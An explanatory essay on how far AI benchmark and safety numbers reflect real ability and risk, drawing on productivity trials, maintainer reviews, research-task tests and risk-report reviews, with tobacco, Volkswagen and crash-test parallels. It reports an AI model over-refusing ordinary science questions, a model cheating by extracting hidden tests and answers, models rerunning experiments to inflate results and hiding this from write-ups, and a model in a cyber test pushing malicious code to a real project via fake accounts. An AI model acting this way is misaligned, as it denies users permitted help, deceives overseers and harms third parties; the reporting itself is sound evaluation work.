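*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began in early 2025 with 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked tasks from their own to-do lists and broke up the big ones, which gave 246 tasks of an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. People also labeled video of the work, separating time spent waiting for the AI from time spent reading its output or cleaning up its code.

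Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*. Random assignment makes the slowdown hard to dismiss for these developers, these tasks and the tools available that spring. But AI tools have changed a lot since then, so the finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold up longer than the slowdown. People's impressions of how much a model helps them are weak evidence, whether favorable or unfavorable.

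METR began a second trial to see how things had changed but could not finish it as planned. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had become so attached to AI that many refused to work without it. In February, METR (2026) published the results it had. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

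METR thinks the true speedup could be much larger than measured, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 60% on a third of them and does nothing for the rest. If the developer withholds that third, the trial will find no effect, although AI saves the developer 20% of the time overall. One participant had already withheld tasks in the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

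The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster as benchmark scores climbed. This is the direction one would expect from rising scores, but the second figure comes from unreliable data. Asking people directly doesn't settle how much AI speeds up work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speedups, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

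### Code that passes and code that people accept

A more direct way to check a score is to ask whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it, would accept the work that earned the score. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests.

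Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also had them judge fixes written by humans. If they accepted 70% of the human fixes and 35% of the AI ones, for example, the AI would count as half as good as the humans. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, maintainers rejected fixes for poor code quality, for breaking unrelated code and for not doing their main job.

A score of 60% might mean that about 30% of the fixes were fit to use. That is a large discount, but decoupling would require it to grow over time. METR saw some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than scores, but treated this as a weaker finding. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each got one try, whereas a human developer would hear the objections and revise, so METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

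In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding skill. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just scored 93.9% on it. Clark's evidence is that most people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. This suggests that the tools are useful. Expert programmers are hard to fool for long about code they have to maintain, though the developers METR studied were experts too. But widespread use is weak evidence on whether a few more points on the test make a model more useful.

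### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

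The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that came from changes that affected everybody at once, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change. That comparison showed about a 1.5-fold increase. Output rose about 12% when developers first used AI, and the rest of the increase built up with use. Heavy users had about a threefold increase and light users had none, although people who were already productive may have used AI more.

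The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell. Goodhart's law predicts cheating when a target is public, and the easiest way to cheat would have been to split work into smaller pieces, which would have made pull requests shorter. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that the extra code was real work but say they can't tell how much it accomplished.

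The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. It coped by automating more of the review. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Engineers did not undo changes any more often than before, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but a slow build-up of badly designed code would not raise that rate for years.

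Three stronger Claude models came out during the study, but developers who used AI did not gain more than colleagues who didn't after any of the releases. This is only weak evidence that higher scores no longer meant more work done, because just 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison. The comparison also misses any benefit that reached the whole company at once, such as better automated reviewers.

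### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has a better sample for that question, with more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

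Commits, the saved sets of changes that programmers use to track their work, rose more with each generation of AI coding tools: by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains also followed the timing of major model launches, but they were smaller at stages closer to a finished product.

| What developers produced | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
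|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

A seller of coding tools could truthfully advertise any row of this table. Lines of code are the modern equivalent of megahertz, because they don't measure what software buyers want.

The shrinkage does not have to mean that the AI's code is bad. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of work from the stage before and new human effort, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes. (The elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all.) With equal weights, which are an assumption for this example, the output of a stage is

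$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 A^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where A is the code coming in, H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, because output can't go above the cube root of 2. A perfect programmer who never tired would move this company's releases by about a quarter until somebody sped up the reviewing. The Pentium 4 had the same trouble with main memory, which did not get faster when the processor did.

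So a small rise in releases could mean that the model is as able as its scores suggest but is held back by the bottleneck, or that it writes a lot of mediocre code that people then throw away. The GitHub data can't fully separate the two explanations. The flat rate of undone changes at He's company supports the first, while the maintainers' rejections support the second. Both probably contribute.

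Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. They found that more apps had launched since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The new apps may be poor, or people may take a while to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit of AI.

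Outside programming, Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks taken from real work there, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task, so progress on office work has been fast. But earning 65% of the marks means doing less than 65% of the job, because a colleague still has to find and fix what the AI got wrong.

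### Problems with no answer to leak

AI solutions to previously unsolved problems are the strongest evidence against decoupling. A model can't have memorised the answer to an open question, and in mathematics a proof checker can confirm a solution, so readers don't have to trust the model, the company or a grader. During 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, in several cases with machine-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems were machine-checked, because the benchmark accepts only proofs that pass Lean.

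People outside the AI companies also get such results. The Decoder reports that a statistics professor at the University of Pennsylvania used GPT-5.6 Sol on a central question about false discoveries. When researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once, some will look true by luck, and a method from 1995 limits the share of reported findings that are false alarms. The model disproved a 30-year-old conjecture in 90 minutes.

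It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects accounts of such discoveries and notes that many of the prompts look generic. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. But people can also contribute expertise when they choose the problem, train the model or verify the solution. This uncertainty about credit does not support the idea that AI mathematics scores are mostly the result of leaked answers.

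Companies tend to announce only the open problems that their models solved. METR (2026), discussing AI's contributions to AI research, warned that this bias makes the results hard to generalize. Epoch's Erdős set is more useful for generalizing because it reports how many problems the model attempted. Astra failed to solve 66 of the 68, at $300 per problem.

If a headline number no longer tracks real performance, it should also stop agreeing with other measures, as megapixels agreed less and less with viewers' ratings. Epoch compared rankings and found that AI benchmarks still mostly agree with each other, though some of that agreement comes from newer models doing better on nearly everything.

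### What a time horizon measures

METR reports a different kind of score, the time horizon, which is meant to express ability in units that people understand. METR finds out how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An 11-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, though the model itself may need minutes.

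To find that point, METR fits a curve of success against human time, which one can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

Once models succeed at most of the available tasks, a few extra successes can change the estimate greatly. With β set to 1 for simplicity, h = t × p/(1 − p). If a suite has twenty 8-hour tasks and nothing longer, a model that solves 12 of them has a horizon of 12 hours, and one that solves 16 has a horizon of 32 hours. Four extra successes, which could come from luck or a lenient grader, nearly triple the estimate.

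This problem arose with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it secretly extracted information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
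|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three results robust, and used other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond its rivals. Few makers in the earlier spec wars published a number alongside reasons to doubt it. But anyone who plots only "11.3 hours" on a chart of progress leaves out nearly everything METR reported.

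### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring judgment. It tests how well a model working on an AI research problem picks the next experiment and draws conclusions from the last one. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems and kept them secret. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model that codes well but has poor ideas gets no advantage.

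The researchers hired 24 human experts, who worked through the same coder with the same budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needed divided by the chip time the model needed for the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall score is a geometric mean, so 8 on one problem and 0.5 on another would average √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

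Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed enormously from problem to problem. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. It also rose in step with Epoch's Capabilities Index, doubling for about every 4.6 points the index gained. That is a good sign for the index, since no company could have trained on these problems, though here too both numbers were rising with time.

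The same runs also support a slower estimate of progress, so someone worried about fast AI progress and someone skeptical of it could each quote TasteVal accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only the quality of the final results, models improved by a factor of two every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Counting chip time probably makes progress look faster because gains on a problem flatten out as work continues. A slightly better model therefore reaches the expert's final level much earlier, and a modest gain in quality saves a lot of time.

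The problems also came with a quick, clean score after every experiment, which real research seldom offers. When the researchers withheld that score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

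### Inventing a method

A test by Epoch AI required more originality. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

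Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying known techniques. Fable's method did not help. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which probably had the paper in their training data, still fell short of the original result.

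This mostly doesn't contradict TasteVal, because TasteVal rewards efficient use of known ideas, while Epoch's test required a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined or adapted published ideas, but none contained a newly invented component, and neither did the human experts' submissions.

Epoch's comparison is also harsher on the models than it looks. It measures them against a human paper that was published because its method worked, and nobody knows how many people spent 3,000 hours of chip time that year and found nothing. Because the test uses one research question and one successful paper, it can show that these two models were not reliable inventors, but not how likely a typical researcher would have been to do better.

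Other evaluators reached a similar conclusion about open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to contrast real research with the narrow, easily checked tasks in most benchmarks. The papers the agents wrote were rejected, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

### How a small budget hides ability

A model may also score low because the test gives it too little to work with, such as too little memory. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.6 Sol played ARC-AGI-3, the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work the game out again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history nearly tripled the score. The better run also produced only a sixth as many output tokens, as MINT Lab points out,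 so the run with the understated score was the more expensive one.

More often the missing resource is money. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem in one $300 attempt, and a proof checker will recognize a success. With ten independent attempts its chance is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%$$

Ten attempts per theorem raise the same model's score on a set of such theorems from 5% to 40%, at $3,000 per theorem. Some older launch scores relied on voting among many answers, which is a weaker method because nothing confirms that the most common answer is right. With a proof checker, the extra attempts produce real proofs, and a mathematician may consider $3,000 a low price for one. But attempts are seldom fully independent, and a model that lacks the key idea will fail all ten in the same way.

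TasteVal may understate models' abilities because it compared them with experts on equal chip time but not equal spending. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced the older Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. In Epoch's test of invention, thousands of dollars' worth of chip time did not help much.

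### Scores and work at one AI company

AI companies use their own models heavily, and Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that a researcher's total output has risen more than twofold (Kwa, 2026). Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and the maintainers' study casts doubt on the assumption that the new code is as good.

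METR then investigated Anthropic with access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November report estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI's own work on AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Anthropic had told investors it might do imminently.

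If AI is speeding up the work of the people who build it, that matters a great deal in practice and is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores have become meaningless. But the doubling is partly a doubling in how fast Epoch's index rises, and that index is made of benchmark scores, so it would also speed up if companies were training ever harder on benchmark-like tasks. Kwa's estimate avoids this circularity by starting from code that engineers merged, but it depends on how much a line of code is worth.

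## Safety numbers, from cigarette tar to AI models

A company that buys an AI coding tool can look at the code its engineers ship with it. Buyers can see much less of a model's safety for themselves, so they depend on published numbers, as smokers depended on tar numbers for decades.

### The smoking machine

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told cigarette makers they could generally publish tar and nicotine figures from one standard test. Tar is the residue in smoke that carries most of its cancer-causing chemicals. According to the FTC, most public health officials then believed that less tar could mean less lung cancer, so a uniform figure for every brand looked useful.

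The test used a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A filter caught the tar, which a technician then weighed. Every brand got identical puffs, so any laboratory could repeat the result.

Cigarette makers began putting rings of tiny holes in their filters that let in air and thin the smoke. If air makes up 80% of a puff, the test machine's 35-millilitre puff contains only 7 millilitres of smoke. But smokers cover some of the holes with their fingers and lips, and they draw harder when they want more nicotine. A smoker who takes 50-millilitre puffs and covers enough holes to cut the air to 40% gets 30 millilitres of smoke per puff, over four times what the machine got from the same cigarette.

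The average machine-measured tar yield of US cigarettes fell from nearly 40 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. But in 1983 the pharmacologist Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured a by-product of nicotine in smokers' blood and found that its level did not track the machine-measured nicotine yield of their brand. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. Some smokers had switched to "light" brands instead of quitting, so the low readings may well have led to deaths.

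The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 25 years after the blood tests. That July, it had published a notice calling the machine readings "relatively poor indicators" of what smokers took in and a bad basis for comparing cigarettes, as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *A second blow to tobacco appeal*. In the final notice, the FTC blamed smokers' tendency to take "bigger, deeper, or more frequent puffs" from lower-rated brands, according to OHS Online's *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded* (2008). The FTC also said its original 1966 rationale "no longer appears valid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes*.

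A 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4 ran at that speed in the buyer's computer, but cigarette tar readings did not reflect how people smoked.

### Volkswagen's test mode

The smoking machine would have misled people even if every cigarette maker had been honest. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled people because the company cheated.

US regulators limit a car's emissions per mile of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and harm the lungs. They measure these emissions in a laboratory, where the car's driven wheels turn on rollers, its speed follows a published schedule, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software used clues like these to detect the test and ran the exhaust controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel or reduced wear on the emissions equipment. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this and said the cars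 emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

The evidence started with a 2014 study in which engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in lab tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, showing that a diesel could do so. The research group that commissioned the study had expected all three to be clean and had hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe.

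### Crash ratings

Crash-test ratings have lasted much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 by running them into a barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40% of the car's width taking the impact. Many cars did badly at first, but over the following years nearly all came to earn the top grade. A test that nearly every car passes doesn't help buyers choose, so the institute added others: a side impact in 2003, roof strength in 2009, and in 2012 a frontal crash in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models to take the 2012 test earned one of the top two grades.

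Carmakers did build to the tests. The 2012 crash test hit the driver's side, and some companies strengthened only that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top driver-side grades, and only one did well enough for a top grade. It began publishing a passenger-side rating the next year.

The institute made its side-impact test harder when the old version no longer distinguished between cars. It raised the barrier's weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 miles per hour. Impact energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so the new barrier hits with 4,200/3,300 × (37/31)², or about 1.8 times, as much energy. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested this way earned the top grade.

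The institute could also check its ratings against deaths on the road. It found that drivers of cars with the top grade in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest grade. Careful people may choose safer cars, which could account for some of that gap. Still, tar ratings went without any such check for a long time, and they failed when researchers compared them with blood samples. The insurers also had a reason to want accurate ratings, since they pay for the crashes.

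### Why buyers can't find out for themselves

Buyers can't check safety numbers the way they can time a program on a computer or look at a camera's photos. A smoker can't tell from the taste of a cigarette whether it will contribute to cancer a decade later. Volkswagen diesel owners couldn't smell that their cars' emissions were illegal, and other people breathed most of the exhaust. Most drivers never have the kind of crash that safety ratings describe. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A misleading clock speed becomes less effective as disappointed buyers compare notes, but a misleading safety number can last as long as nobody takes independent measurements.

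AI is partly a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after using it. People notice if a chatbot refuses too many of their questions, but they seldom notice a wrong answer on a subject they know nothing about. An ordinary user will never see what the same model does for a criminal, or as an unsupervised agent running overnight in another company's network.

### What AI companies publish

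The safety numbers in AI announcements and system cards are mostly of five kinds.

| Number | What it describes | An easy way to misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests a model turns down | A model that turns down everything scores 100% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts to get round the safeguards that work | Attackers can try more than once |
| Misalignment score | How often a model does something its developers don't want in staged situations | The model may recognise the staging |
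| Hallucination rate | How often a model invents facts | Testers divide by different totals |
| Risk level | A company's judgement, such as "low" | It looks like a measurement |

A model's refusal rate for harmful requests should be reported with its refusal rate for harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter stops 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 requests it stops are harmless. A company could still truthfully advertise that the filter stops 99% of harmful requests. Claude Fable 5's refusals of ordinary science questions in Agents' Last Exam show how serious the problem of refusing harmless requests can be.

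Attack success rates usually make the danger look smaller than it is. If 1% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The same model could therefore be reported as having a success rate of 1% per attempt or 63% per attacker.

### One hallucination rate, several denominators

Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and W the share answered wrongly, then

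$$h=\frac{W}{1-C},\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=h\,(1-C)$$

The firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. These rates don't mean that more than half of Astra's answers are false, or that it makes things up five times as often as Carbon. The table uses two imaginary models with these rates and invented accuracies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 90% | 50% |
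| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of the questions it answers | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Declines to answer | 4.1% | 44.5% |

Model A's error rate is five times B's on the first measure, about the same on the second and lower on the third. A answers 96% of questions and gets about one in sixteen of those answers wrong. B answers 56% and gets one in ten wrong. Out of all questions, A therefore gets 40 percentage points more right and only 0.4 points more wrong. If a refusal neither helps nor harms the user, A is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

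Artificial Analysis had a good reason to divide by the number of questions a model missed. Doing so separates the model's tendency to guess from how much it knows, which developers need when training models to admit ignorance. The resulting rate is less useful to a person deciding how far to trust an answer. None of these figures carries over directly to daily use, because the questions people ask may be much easier or harder than the test's. Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, and a regulator has taken legal action over one.

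### No failures in 300 trials

Some of the most reassuring safety results are zeros. In 300 independent trials, a model that fails with probability p gets through without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

Three hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they do little to show whether it is one in 200 or one in a billion. At a 1% failure rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day fails 10,000 of them. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

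The calculation also covers only inputs like the ones in the test. Volkswagen's diesels would have passed 300 roller tests in a row.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

A score may also measure the wrong quality, however many trials it is based on. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. They worry that a company could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise along with its other scores, and present that as progress on safety.

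The researchers collected scores for 26 chat models on a set of capability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8k. They put the tests on the same scale and found the single combination of scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's value on this combination became its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score, reversing the benchmark's scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

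| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
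| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams, correlate at 0.82. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than the capability tests typically did with each other. The bias tests mostly measured something other than general ability. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

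The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, while 0.81 is compatible with about 0.6 to 0.9. Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

Two numbers that both claim to measure the same safety property can behave quite differently. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70% of the time when it gives 70% as its confidence. Ren and colleagues compared the models on a direct measure of calibration error, which had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, and on the Brier score, which had one of 0.96. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has perfect calibration, and its Brier score is

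$$0.9\,(1-0.9)^2+0.1\,(0-0.9)^2=0.09$$

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. An equally well-calibrated model would score lower if it were more accurate. The Brier score therefore works well for comparing two ways of calibrating one model, but between models it mostly rewards accuracy.

Developers have made the mistake the paper describes, treating scores that rise with capability as safety results. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had done this with one part of a bias test called BBQ. The questions in that part give the model enough information to answer, and it serves as a check on the part where they don't. Scores on it have a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

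A safety property can be real and still improve with ability. A better driver has fewer crashes, and if larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are safer, however the improvement is classified statistically. The paper's criticism still holds because it concerns what gets credit for the improvement. A company that advertises a higher TruthfulQA score as the result of its safety work may have done no safety work. That may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to a regulator trying to work out whether safety is keeping up with capability.

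The tests have also changed since 2024. Few companies now lead with multiple-choice questions about ethics, and the alignment rows in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra record what models did as agents. These newer tests are closer to the propensity tests that *Safetywashing* found least correlated with capability, but they also have problems. The AI-run audit by Wang and colleagues reported faults over three times as often in safety and alignment tasks as in mathematics.

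Their results are also hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on those benchmarks.

### "Low" risk

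Companies also sum up their safety evidence in a risk level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as one of several threats and supports its rating with a chain of claims. Among other things, it claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The report also has a section on its limitations and Claude's review of the argument.

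*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review, notes that Anthropic's misalignment risk level rose that month from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also retroactively raised its risk estimate for known chemical and biological threats, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had missed. During those months, anyone relying on the published level was relying on a partly missing safeguard, and no customer could have noticed.

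METR, the nonprofit that runs the time-horizon tests, has reviewed parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. But the reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

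It matters a lot why a model's risk is rated low. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chances that a model has a harmful aim, that it can do enormous damage, and that the safeguards miss it. If these are 5%, 0.1% and 20%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.001%. If the next model raises the second figure to 10% and nothing else changes, the chance is 0.1%, a hundred times higher. A low rating based on weak abilities can be out of date as soon as the next model is released, and releases are now only weeks apart.

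Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an equally careful outsider reading the published report would have been too reassured.

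METR had much more access for its next review, including a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

### What the July incident added

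The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, learned in July that its own tests could cause trouble. It was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the conditions were deliberately permissive: the agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project instead of the simulated network. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

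Even a simple count of what happened can be reported in several ways. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 forbidden actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Both are correct, but neither is the rate for paying customers, who would have had the filters switched on. Some exercises were also faulty, because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.

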